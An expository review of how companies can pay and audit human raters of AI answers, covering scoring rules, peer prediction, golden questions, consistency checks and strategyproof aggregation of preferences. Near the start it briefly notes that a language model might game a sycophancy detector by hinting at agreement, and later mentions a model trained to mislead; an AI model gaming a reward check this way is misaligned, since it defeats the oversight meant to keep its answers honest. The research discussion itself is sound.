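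Modelling raters separately avoids having to call either group wrong. *PEBS* (2026) points out that pooling everyone's labels produces an average rater who may not resemble any actual person. It instead adjusts for how each rater uses the scale and pulls individual estimates towards the overall pattern, so that a few odd labels don't count for too much. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly describes each rater as having their own reward function. With enough labels, a company could fit a reward model for each group and see where the groups disagree.

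Training a separate reward model for each group works well for a disagreement about a joke, where the company might give different users different answers. But if one group prefers a false claim about vaccines, its reward model would score the falsehood highly. The company can't tell from the labels alone which kind of disagreement it has.

When every group shares an error, the correction has to come from outside the ratings. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common than in the starting model. They proved that this method does so with the smallest possible change to the trained model, but they did not test it. The company would also need a program to detect these answers, and the language model might learn to exploit the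 program's mistakes, for example by hinting at agreement without stating it.

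## Can raters be paid for truthful answers when there is no answer key?

Statistical corrections can only reweight the labels raters have already given. A company could also try to get better labels by paying raters so that honest, careful answers earn the most. Such a payment scheme is fairly easy to design if someone will later establish the right answer, and much harder if nobody will.

Most of the work on paying for truthful answers without an answer key consists of proofs about what a person who wants money should do. The experiments varied the payment method or its explanation, but participants mostly guessed probabilities, made forecasts or classified content, and none rated AI answers.

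### When experts will settle the question later

Suppose a panel of doctors will judge a pair of medical answers next month. Today the company asks a rater how likely the doctors are to prefer answer A. The rater states a probability, q, and gets a share of a bonus that depends on the verdict:

share if the doctors choose A = 1 − (1 − q)²

share if the doctors choose B = 1 − q²

This is the quadratic rule, or Brier rule. If the rater really thinks that A has a probability of p, the expected share is:

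p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The rater controls only the last term, (q − p)². It is zero when the rater states the probability they actually believe and reduces the payment otherwise, so raters earn the most by answering honestly, whatever they believe. A payment formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Some formulas that look just as reasonable don't have it. If the company paid a share of q when the doctors chose A and 1 − q when they chose B, a rater who was 70% sure of A would expect 58% of the bonus for saying so and 70% for claiming to be certain. Under the quadratic rule, the same rater does best by saying 70%:

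| Stated probability of A | Share if the doctors choose A | Share if they choose B | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

But the differences are small. On a 50-cent bonus, saying 60% costs this rater half a cent, and feigning certainty costs 4.5 cents. A rater who got 5 cents' worth of pleasure from backing an answer that flatters their party would feign certainty. If the pleasure instead grew steadily with the stated probability, up to 10 cents at 100%, the rater would do best by saying 80%. Raising the bonus to $5 would lower that to 71%.

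The quadratic rule also works only if raters care solely about their average earnings. Cautious people may shift their answers towards 50% to avoid ending up with very little. Economists therefore often use the binarized scoring rule, which turns the share into a chance of winning a fixed prize. But *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that even this rule fails if the prize is worth more to the rater after one verdict than after the other. Suppose the rater who is 70% sure of A will lose a project if the doctors choose B, and would then value money twice as much. That rater does best by saying 54%, because the lower figure gives a better chance of winning the prize if the project is lost.

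### What people do when they see the formula

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people tell the truth under the binarized rule. They told students in Pittsburgh that a computer would select either a red urn or a blue one, and gave them the probability of each, such as an 80% chance of red. The students then had to say how likely red was, with an $8 prize at stake, and could answer correctly by repeating the probability shown on the screen.

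All the students learned that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. In the group told nothing more about the payment, 21.7% of reports were false, compared with 41.5% in a group that also saw the chance of winning for each possible report. Most of the extra false reports were between the true probability and 50%.

A student who knew that red had an 80% chance had an 84% chance of winning the prize by saying 80%, and an 83% chance by saying 70%. Saying 70% could still look better to a student who overlooked that red was four times as likely as blue, because it lowered the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn was red but raised it from 36% to 51% if the urn was blue. Some students said 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

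The students seem to have understood the question, since most of them answered it correctly when they didn't see the numbers. When Danz and colleagues dropped the question and just asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of winning chances, most didn't choose the best pair. Another group of students started with only the assurance but saw their actual chance of winning after each round. Their share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Raters who worked under such a rule every day would probably also learn to give false reports.

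*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the lean towards 50%, though it reanalyses the original data rather than testing new people. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people made larger errors under the binarized rule than when they got no reward for accuracy. The rule also took them more time and effort.

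Both of the main groups in Pittsburgh could win the same $8 and only the explanation differed, so this doesn't mean that a stake makes people less honest. The experiments also told people the probability, and payment might help more when people have to research the answer. But when Danz and colleagues asked students to revise their estimates after seeing a ball from the urn, which takes some thought, those who saw the winning chances were again further from the correct answer.

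Danz and colleagues suggest simpler payment schemes, such as asking which outcome is most likely and paying only if the answer is right. This suits preference labels well. If the company pays 50 cents when the doctors choose the same answer as the rater, someone who is 70% sure of A expects 35 cents for choosing A and 15 cents for choosing B. Choosing B for pleasure now costs the rater 20 cents on average. The company doesn't learn how sure the rater was, but an ordinary preference label doesn't record that either.

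### Paying for "don't know"

A company can learn something about raters' confidence by also paying them for saying that they can't judge. If a right answer pays 50 cents, a wrong one nothing and "cannot judge" 35 cents, raters earn the most by answering only when they are more than 70% sure. The company can set this threshold anywhere above 50% by changing the payment for "cannot judge". If that payment were below 25 cents, raters would earn more on average by guessing, because a random guess between two answers is right half the time.

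Paying for "cannot judge" can also influence people whom a reward for accuracy can't. If a correct answer pays 50 cents, someone who thinks two answers are equally likely, and gets 5 cents' worth of pleasure from choosing one of them, expects 30 cents' worth from that choice. They would do better to choose "cannot judge" if it pays 35 cents. This may be why paying for "don't know" removed so many partisan answers in the 2012 experiment by Bullock and colleagues.

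Raters can, however, collect this payment without reading anything. In the earlier example, careful reading took 60 cents' worth of effort and gave a 90% chance of being right. If raters have to choose an answer, careful reading is more worthwhile than a quick look once the bonus for a right answer exceeds $1.67. If they can instead say "cannot judge" at once for 70% of the bonus, the bonus has to exceed $3. To discourage this, a company could limit how often each rater uses the option, or ask what knowledge the task needed. GlobalLogic's raters already have to add a note when a prompt is outside their field, and this payment would give them a reason to add it honestly.

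### Paying for agreement

When the right answer will never be known, a company can compare raters' answers with one another. The simplest method, output agreement, pays two people if they give the same answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in 2004 in a computer game where two strangers saw the same picture and scored when their descriptions matched. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such schemes, illustrates the method's weakness with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species has a better chance of scoring with "lynx" than with "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know which kind it is.

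The same thing can happen with AI answers. Suppose raters mark each of 100 answers as fine or misleading. Any two honest raters agree that 60 are fine and 10 are misleading, and they disagree about the other 30, with each rater marking a different 15 as misleading. Each rater therefore marks 25 answers as misleading, and the other rater agrees about only 10 of those. So a rater who thinks an answer is misleading has a 40% chance of matching the other rater by telling the truth and a 60% chance by calling it fine.

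Peer prediction schemes try to correct this by basing pay on how a person's answer relates to other people's answers, not just on whether they match. The peer truth serum pays $1 divided by the answer's frequency for each match. A match on "fine", which raters choose 75% of the time, pays $1.33, and a match on "misleading", which they choose 25% of the time, pays $4.

Another scheme, correlated agreement, pays raters when their marks on the same answer match but charges them when their marks on unrelated answers match. Suppose Ana and Ben both mark answer 1 as misleading, which earns Ana $1. The software then compares her mark for answer 1 with Ben's mark for answer 2, and she loses the dollar if he marked that one as misleading too. A rater who thinks an answer is misleading and says so has a 40% chance of the dollar and a 25% chance of the charge, so she earns 15 cents on average.

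| What the rater thinks and says | $1 for a match | Peer truth serum | Correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks fine, says fine | $0.80 | $1.07 | +$0.05 |
| Thinks fine, says misleading | $0.20 | $0.80 | −$0.05 |
| Thinks misleading, says misleading | $0.40 | $1.60 | +$0.15 |
| Thinks misleading, says fine | $0.60 | $0.80 | −$0.15 |
| Always honest, on average | $0.70 | $1.20 | +$0.075 |
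| Always says fine | $0.75 | $1.00 | $0.00 |

Under output agreement, raters earn more by calling every answer fine than by being honest. Under the other two schemes, raters earn the most by being honest, as long as the other raters are honest too.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking people what they think and how many others will give each answer. The highest scores go to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. In the example, raters who think an answer is misleading expect 40% of the others to agree with them, while raters who think it is fine expect only 20% to call it misleading. A rater in the first group therefore expects 40% of raters to say "misleading" but the average prediction to be only about 28%. Because she expects her opinion to be more common than predicted, she should report it even though she believes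 she is in the minority.

The Bayesian truth serum needs enough raters per item to measure how common each answer is, but most pairs of AI answers get only a few labels. It also requires twice as many questions. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) splits the questions between people. Some predict the average opinion, and a proper scoring rule rewards accurate predictions. The company uses these predictions to work out the likely truth, then scores everyone else against it as if it were an answer key.

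All these schemes assume that a rater's impression has only as many levels as the answer form. Real impressions are finer than that, and a rater may find an answer only just acceptable. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that people whose impression is close to the line between two options may earn more by misreporting. For preference labels, this happens in comparisons between responses the rater finds almost equally good. In Wu's experiments with swapped labels, errors on close comparisons harmed the reward model most.

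### Newer schemes for raters

Peer prediction usually guarantees only that honest raters earn the most on average. But for many raters, it matters more to pass a threshold, such as the score they need to keep getting work. In the peer truth serum example, an honest rater has a 10% chance of the $4 match on any given answer, while one who always says "misleading" has a 25% chance. The second rater earns less on average but does better if only the top score counts.

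Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore looked for schemes in which, whatever the target score, honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching it. One way is to hold a lottery for a single fixed prize, in which a higher score gives a better chance of winning. This works for anyone who wants the prize, but luck hides much of the difference between careful and careless work. Splitting the tasks into groups and holding a separate lottery for each reduces the effect of luck.

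They also propose enforced agreement, a new scheme for tasks with two possible answers. The company decides in advance how often each answer should appear. If the quota for "misleading" is 25 out of 100 and a rater uses it only 10 times, the software switches 15 randomly chosen marks from "fine" to "misleading" before comparing them with another rater's. Calling everything fine then earns nothing extra. Of the schemes with this stronger guarantee, enforced agreement responded most to raters' effort when there were two possible answers. However, a quota might annoy a rater whose batch contained few misleading answers.

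Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, designed a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement for choices between two AI answers. In their theory, raters choose how hard to work and whether to be truthful, and the assumptions about raters are the same as those in reward models. They want the scheme to meet three conditions, one of which is that raters shouldn't be able to settle into a profitable routine without looking at the answers. They say only that they "hope to prove" it meets these conditions.

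Most of the older proofs also assume that all raters start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion is and how opinions go together. Raters from different countries or political parties don't. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, proved that answering honestly is still approximately the best strategy if the pool is large and diverse enough. In their scheme, an independent judge predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer. The more that second answer improves the prediction, the more the participant who gave it earns. A lie tailored to one judge or participant stops being profitable when there are many of them.

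The proof requires a very large pool, though. In the example with misleading answers, suppose raters' estimates of how common each opinion is differ by up to a factor of two. The formula then gives roughly 9,400 raters for each answer, and as many judges, as the number needed to be 95% sure that lying could gain a rater no more than about half of what honest raters earn on average. A smaller pool may well be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case. Qiu and colleagues tested the scheme on AI models, not on human raters. Training on the scheme's scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost when they trained it to mislead, even though the judge was a far smaller model.

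### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) was an early test of financial and social incentives in an online labour market, where workers analysed the content of a website. Accuracy improved when workers had money at stake and were asked to think about how their peers would respond. The other incentives generally had weak effects. Workers in India did significantly worse than those in the United States whatever the incentive, and results depended heavily on the task's difficulty. The trial is some evidence that thinking about peers can make paid workers more careful, but it doesn't show that they would report an opinion they expected few others to share.

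People can also learn to cheat such schemes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a 2014 experiment in which Alice Gao and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers play a very simple peer prediction game many times. The workers soon settled on false reports that paid better than the truth, while a group on fixed pay was more honest. The game made cheating easy because it showed the possible earnings and repeated the same choice. Honesty also took no effort, so fixed pay would probably do less well on a task that required careful reading.

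Tests of the Bayesian truth serum have mostly avoided this problem by not explaining the scheme. Researchers tell people only that truthful answers will earn the most. The review calls this "the intimidation method" and finds that it reliably makes answers more accurate. This fits the Pittsburgh result, in which students who got only an assurance made the fewest false reports. But without an answer key, the assurance is true only if the other participants are honest and the scheme's other assumptions hold. If a company gave full-time raters this assurance, it might lose their trust once they compared their earnings.

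### When raters share a mistake

The main objection to all these schemes is that they reward whatever raters have in common, including a shared bias. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays. A student can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance. If all the students grade by length, they agree with one another more than if they had read the essays.

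Raters choosing between two AI answers could do the same. Suppose careful raters agree 70% of the time, and the company shuffles the order of the answers so that choices on unrelated pairs match 50% of the time. If a match is worth $1, correlated agreement pays careful raters 20 cents per pair. If all raters choose the longer answer, they always match on the same pair but still match only half the time on unrelated pairs, so each earns 50 cents per pair without reading anything. They don't need to conspire, because hurried raters may already be using length as a shortcut. Gao and colleagues proved that no scheme based only on raters' reports can rule this out unless the company already knows how raters' impressions are related.

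Raters can also sincerely agree on a wrong answer. If nine out of ten believe the same medical myth, most schemes pay those nine more for agreeing than they pay the one who knows the myth is false.

The Bayesian truth serum offers a partial answer. It rewards answers that are more common than raters predict, which can favor the truth because people who know it can often predict other people's mistakes. Suppose 30% of raters notice a hidden error in a proof and expect 40% of raters to call the proof wrong, while the rest expect only 5% to do so. The average prediction is then 15.5%, about half the actual share, so "wrong" scores well despite being the minority answer. But any opinion that raters underestimate also scores well. If 10% of raters believe that vaccines contain tracking chips and the average prediction is 4%, the method rewards that belief. And on a familiar political dispute,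 each side may predict the other's share accurately, in which case neither answer scores well.

*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports that bonuses based on the peer truth serum corrected workers' biases in experiments and increased accuracy by up to 80%. That was the best result of several experiments, so the typical gain was presumably smaller. The scheme pays workers little for matching a peer on a common answer, which should help when workers give that answer out of habit but some of them notice something else. It can't help if nobody notices anything else, as with the medical myth.

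A company can also choose whom to compare a rater with. In a forecasting experiment that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2021, some of the 1,284 participants earned more for correctly predicting the forecasts of people with an excellent record. These participants were significantly more accurate than those who earned nothing for accuracy, and about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes. Participants who expect the reference group to be right have good reason to work out the true answer.

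To stop raters agreeing on length, the company could show the second rater versions of the two answers trimmed to equal length. Choosing the longer answer would then not help the first rater match the second. This works only for a bias the company has already thought of. Finally, the company can mix in some checks by people it trusts. Gao and colleagues found such checks so effective that peer comparisons may not be worth adding.

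### Raters who want to steer the model

All these schemes assume that raters care about their pay but not about what the model says. Some raters do care what it says, and that doesn't necessarily make them accurate. A psychiatrist who knows that patients will read the approved answers wants those answers to be right. But a rater who owns shares in a drug company may want the model to recommend its drug, and false labels may be the best way to achieve that. If the rater expects to gain thousands of dollars, a 50-cent bonus for accuracy is too small to prevent this.

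A rater can't exaggerate the strength of a preference in a single label but can do so across many. Someone who slightly prefers answers that criticise landlords might honestly choose them 60% of the time, which gives those answers a lead of 0.41 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Choosing them 95% of the time would raise the lead to 2.94, about seven times the honest figure.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by doing this. They proved that existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the model almost useless to everyone else by pretending to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that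 none of the raters care about. This gives the rater influence over the features the raters disagree about.

Making the method strategyproof can also greatly reduce how much raters benefit. With ten raters, the average rater may get only a tenth of the benefit that the best possible model would have given. The proof relies on the classic theorem that a voting rule immune to manipulation must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater can leave the other nine with nothing. Choosing between two fixed options gives nobody a reason to vote for the one they like less, but both may be bad compared with the countless other answers a model could give.

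Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on the median. Suppose five raters want a model's caution about legal advice to be at 20, 35, 50, 60 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the company uses the average, it gets 47, and the rater who wants 60 can raise that to 55 by saying 100. If it uses the median, it gets 50 whether this rater says 60 or 100. The rater can move the median only by saying less than 50, which moves it further from the 60 they want.

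Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of the answers, and is conservative where there are few labels. Raters can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are uncertain, but quadrupling the labels from each rater roughly halves the most they could gain. As the numbers of both raters and labels increase, the trained model approaches the best one for the group. This result depends on extra assumptions, including that the model can vary each feature independently of the others.

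The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If three-quarters of raters mildly enjoy a joke about religion and one-quarter find it deeply hurtful, the median rater mildly enjoys it, and the model keeps telling it. An average would give more weight to the raters who were hurt, but also to any who only pretended to be.

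## Do checks with consequences make raters more reliable?

A company that can find out the right answer to even a few of its rating tasks can use consequential audits, in which it checks a random sample of each rater's work and adjusts the rater's pay or access to further work based on the result. This is simpler than paying raters based on how their answers relate to one another's. Audits improve the ratings only if the consequences of each check are large enough and careful work makes passing more likely.

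Most research on audits with consequences for raters consists of proofs and simulations. The main experiment in which people compared AI answers offered everyone the same bonus, so it didn't vary the stakes.

### How much has to depend on each check?

A rater who cares only about money and effort will read carefully if:

audit rate × value of passing × gain in the chance of passing > cost of the extra effort

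Gao and colleagues derive such a condition for a scheme that pays a fixed amount for every unchecked task. The rater gets that amount either way, so it doesn't affect the condition.

Suppose careful reading takes five extra minutes and the rater values their time at $20 an hour, so the effort costs $1.67. It raises the chance of passing a check from 60% to 90%, and the company checks 5% of tasks. Passing then has to be worth:

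$1.67 / (0.05 × 0.30) = $111

That is more than five hours' pay for a single check. The company would need $28 if it checked 20% of tasks and $556 if it checked 1%.

A company could offer the $111 as a bonus, but careful raters would then earn an average of $5 extra per task for $1.67 of effort, and raters who only glanced at the answers would still earn $3.33 extra. Fines would avoid this waste. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a few checks are enough if the penalties are harsh enough, but that pay usually can't go below zero. A company can't take $111 from someone who earned $3 for the task.

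A company can penalize raters who fail checks by no longer giving them work. If dismissal would cost a rater $2,000 in lost earnings, a failed check that raises the chance of dismissal by about 5.6 percentage points carries the same expected loss as a $111 fine. This threat costs the company nothing extra, which helps explain why it is the usual one. Future work can also be a reward. *Confirmation bias* (2025) offered some Prolific participants £6 and a likely invitation to more exclusive studies if an AI assistant that imitated their strategy became at least 10 percentage points more accurate.

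The threat of dismissal is weak for workers who expect the project to end next week anyway, as several of Mercor's did. Raters also have to believe that care affects the result, and few workers in the union survey found the standards for keeping their work completely clear. A rater who thinks dismissals are arbitrary sees no reason to read carefully, even if they aren't arbitrary. Some raters are already doing their best, which may be why the accuracy bonus in *Human-AI Complementarity* made so little difference.

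### Hidden tests

A golden question is a task with a known answer, hidden among ordinary tasks. According to *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021), researchers usually decide how often these questions appear and exclude workers who score below a threshold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of golden questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. That means 20 questions for 400 labels (5%) and 100 for 10,000 labels (1%). The rule is meant for estimating a worker's accuracy. A company that also wants to motivate the worker would need a much larger stake at 1% than at 5%.

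*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* sets two criteria for golden questions about preferences. The answer must be certain, because otherwise a "wrong" choice may only be a difference of taste. The question must also look like the others, or raters will save their effort for the tests. The researchers suggest having a reward model find the pairs it is most confident about and experts choose among them. For the tenth of pairs where the model was most confident, its choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets, though the labels in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people.

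A reward model may have learned raters' shortcuts. If it scores long answers higher, the better answer will also be much longer in many of the pairs with its most confident scores, and a rater who judges by length will pass a check built from them. These pairs are also likely to be easy to judge. If a quick look is right 95% of the time on golden questions and careful reading 99%, the stake in the example rises from $111 to $833. In a good golden question, the correct choice is clear to anyone who reads both answers to the end but not obvious at a glance. For example, one answer might be fluent medical advice with a tenfold dosing error in its fourth paragraph.

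Raters can also learn to spot the tests. When the pool of test questions is small, questions recur, and workers recognise and flag them. With a pool of 20 and 40 hidden tests a month, a rater would see each question about twice a month. A rater who recognises half the tests can read those carefully and skim everything else. The stake then has to double to $222, because only the tests they don't recognise give them a reason to read ordinary tasks carefully. If they recognise every test, no stake is large enough to give them that reason.

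A company can avoid this by choosing which tasks to check after the rater has finished them. But somebody trustworthy then has to rate those tasks again, and *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) notes that this work grows in proportion to the number of workers. The paper proposes a hierarchy in which a supervisor checks only the top layer of workers, and each layer's answers are used to check the layer below. If each worker's answers are used to check ten others, a supervisor who checks ten people can cover 1,110 workers in three layers. But a mistake shared by the top layer would become the standard for everyone else.

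### An experiment with golden questions

The golden-questions paper also reports an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each person judged which of two AI answers was safer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Everyone received base pay, plus a 50% bonus if they got both golden questions right. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like ordinary pairs. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer. The table shows how accurate people were on the remaining seven pairs.

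| Type of golden question | Got both right | Missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions seem to have been better at separating careful raters from careless ones. But with 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Even the larger gap is less than one pair out of seven.

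The researchers suggest that ordinary-looking golden questions also influence how raters behave. Their design can't show that having money at stake made anyone more careful, because both groups had the same bonus and nobody worked without one. It does show that golden questions can sort raters. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the sorting might work less well on close comparisons.

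### When honest raters disagree

For most prompts, no answer is certain to be correct, so companies compare the rater's choice with an expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how little this comparison can reveal. In its model, a rater either considers a pair of answers carefully or picks one at random.

Suppose 95% of careful people, experts included, prefer answer A. A careful rater then agrees with an expert 90.5% of the time, and a rater who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time, so about a dozen checks are usually enough to tell them apart. If only 60% prefer A, the careful rater agrees with an expert 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It would then take about 6,800 checks to distinguish the careful rater from the random one with a 5% chance of error either way.

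The stake needed also grows, because careful reading now raises the chance of passing by only 2 percentage points. In the earlier example, passing would have to be worth $1,667, and the careful rater would still fail 48% of the checks.

Real datasets mix clear and close comparisons. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would need to check about 100 to 500 pairs per rater to judge with reasonable confidence how careful that rater was. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows what share of people prefer each answer. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week and is assessed weekly, the expert might have to redo half the work. The company could hire the expert as a rater instead, but someone would still have to check the expert's work. Spreading the checks over several months would be cheaper, if the rater stays that long.

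Raters may also find it easier to copy the auditor's opinions than to form their own. Among the psychiatrists who rated mental-health advice, Rater C applied a stricter rule than Rater A and gave 2s where Rater A gave 4s. If Rater A had been the auditor, Rater C would have failed repeatedly, and could have started passing by giving 4s while still thinking the advice deserved 2s. The company would have seen agreement rise and might have mistaken it for better work. If Rater C had kept giving 2s, the company might have dismissed a conscientious psychiatrist.

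A company can reduce this risk by failing a rating only when several auditors independently reject it. It can also limit audits to the parts of a judgement that have a definite answer, such as whether a source cited by the AI exists.

### Asking the same rater twice

Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring, in which the company shows a rater some pairs a second time and counts how often they make the same choice. Someone who picks at random will match their first choice half the time. A careful rater will match it with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for occasional changes of mind. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful matches 95% of the time, and one who is careful with 80% of pairs and picks at random on the rest matches 86% of the time.

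These figures don't depend on whether other people agree with the rater. In Liu and colleagues' calculations, repeats therefore tended to identify careless raters with fewer checks than an expert needed. The advantage was largest on the dataset with the closest comparisons. The company also has to pay only the rater for the extra labels, not an expert.

Repeating questions has an advantage over checking answers against an expert's only if careful raters have settled preferences. If raters split 60–40 because two groups hold firm, opposite views, careful raters in both groups will repeat their choices. But if everyone finds the answers almost equally good and picks A 60% of the time, a careful rater will match their own earlier choice only 52% of the time, and repeated questions will be no more informative than expert checks.

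The calculations use assumed values of δ, so they don't show which case is more common. The students who judged AI answers in two formats often contradicted their own scores, though the change of format may partly explain this.

Raters with a consistent bias also pass consistency checks, so a bonus for consistency would pay more to a rater who always picks the longer answer than to a careful reader. Removing inconsistent raters can also remove careful readers, which may have happened in the analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues.

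For these reasons, unannounced repeats seem better suited to finding people who click at random than to setting anyone's pay. The company could also change the pair the second time, for example by cutting filler from the longer answer. A rater who judged by length might then switch to the other answer, while one who judged the content should not.

### How many checks does a bonus need?

The simplest contract pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the rater passes enough checks. A rule that lets raters keep working only if they score above a certain level has the same form. The table shows the chance of reaching a pass mark of 80%.

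| Rater's accuracy | 10 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | Almost zero |
| 85% | 82% | 93% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.9% |

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of missing the pass mark in a review of ten checks. If the company held such a review every month and dismissed everyone who missed the mark, this rater would have a 58% chance of being dismissed within a year. With 100 checks a month, the chance of dismissal within a year would be about 1%. But a rater who did six tasks an hour for 29 hours a week would do roughly 750 a month, and checking 5% of them would give only 38 checks.

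A company needs more checks to judge raters fairly than to motivate them. Liu and colleagues show that if raters cared only about their average earnings, payment could motivate them just as well with one check as with many. But most people dislike risk, and a careful rater's income depends more on luck when there are fewer checks.

More checks make it easier for raters to work out how much effort is enough. With 100 checks and a pass mark of 80%, a rater can let their accuracy slip from 90% to 85% and still have a 93% chance of the bonus. The company could raise the pass mark to 90%, but then a rater who is right 90% of the time would have a 42% chance of missing the bonus.

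Because of this conflict, each extra check makes a bonus only slightly more effective. Liu and colleagues measure how much worse off the company is than if it could observe raters' care directly. With a bonus, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If the company instead pays a fixed amount for each check passed, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 25 checks to 100 would reduce the loss by about 58% with a bonus and by 75% with pay per check. These rates apply to large numbers of checks and don't show how big the loss is to begin with. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred.

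### Do peer comparisons save checks?

Gao and colleagues proved that it can backfire for a company to use peer prediction on some tasks so that it can check fewer. In the earlier example, suppose a rater who takes only a quick look picks the longer answer, which is right 60% of the time. For unchecked tasks, the company uses correlated agreement, paying $1 for each match and deducting $1 for each match on unrelated pairs.

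If all the other raters judge by length, a rater who does the same earns 50 cents on each unchecked pair. A rater who reads carefully matches the others only 58% of the time and earns 8 cents. Careful reading therefore costs 42 cents in lost pay for agreement, in addition to $1.67 in effort. With $111 at stake, the company would have to check 6.2% of tasks instead of 5%.

Peer comparisons reinforce whichever habit most raters already have, so they help if everyone else reads carefully. In that case, reading earns a rater 32 cents on an unchecked pair and judging by length earns 8 cents, so the company needs to check only 4.3% of tasks.

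Gao and colleagues compared how much access to the truth different schemes needed to guarantee that raters couldn't all do better by being careless together. Plain checks needed no more than any of the combined schemes they examined. Plain checks also let each rater decide how carefully to work without guessing what the others will do. Two of the researchers had already helped build a system of this kind for students who graded one another's work, and found that it worked well over three years in a large class. That result may not carry over to low-stakes raters, because students can fail a course and teaching assistants could supply trusted marks.

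Xu and colleagues object that the proof fixes the size of the payments, although a company could check fewer tasks by making more pay depend on each check. The proof also assumes that careless raters all see the same signal, which takes little effort to get. In their simulations, where 50 raters competed for pay based on rank, some peer schemes motivated moderate effort about as well as checking half the tasks did.

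Careless raters in those simulations answered at random, so they shared no shortcut. Xu and colleagues accept that shared shortcuts are a serious problem when people rate AI answers, because it is much easier to tell whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. A company that suspects its raters of judging answers by length should therefore start with plain checks.

### Users who have nothing to lose

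Golden questions and repeats don't suit ordinary users, who write their own prompts and have no obligation to answer anything twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose estimating how attentive each user is from the choices they already make. The company shows users two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer 74% of the time, an attentive user would pick it about 37 times in 50 choices, while someone who paid attention only a fifth of the time and otherwise chose at random would pick it about 27 times. The company can then discard the choices of users who seem inattentive.

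Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users. Attentive choices came from a reward model, and inattentive ones were random. A language model trained on all the choices beat its original version in 60% of comparisons, and one trained only on the more attentive users' choices did so in 64%. When both answers came from the same model, dropping users made no difference, because nothing distinguished attentive users from the rest.

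Real users may not fit this pattern. Someone who likes short answers might often prefer the weaker model and look careless. If the stronger model also flatters more, a user who enjoys flattery will look attentive. The company also has to know how often attentive people prefer the stronger model. A user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive if attentive people also pick it 60% of the time, or attentive only a fifth of the time if attentive people always pick it. Cai and Li suggest estimating this rate by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of pairs, but the company would then be judging its users' attention partly by its own experts' taste.

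Users lose nothing when a company ignores their clicks, so this method can't make them more careful. Cai and Li mention credits or badges as possible rewards for attentive feedback. If users valued these rewards, they would have a reason to guess which answer came from the stronger model.

### Having to use what one picks

Having to use what they choose can give people a stake in the choice, even without an answer key. Conlon and Schwardmann arranged this for 1% of the participants in their experiment on flattering assistants.

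The audit condition applies here too, with the audit rate replaced by the chance that the user's choice takes effect. Suppose having the better of two assistants for a month is worth $20 to a user, and five minutes of careful comparison raises the chance of picking it from 60% to 90%. If the choice takes effect 1% of the time, the comparison gains the user 6 cents on average, far less than the $1.67 it costs. The choice would have to take effect at least 28% of the time for the comparison to be worthwhile. Conlon and Schwardmann gave everyone the same 1% chance, so their experiment can't show whether a higher chance makes people choose differently.

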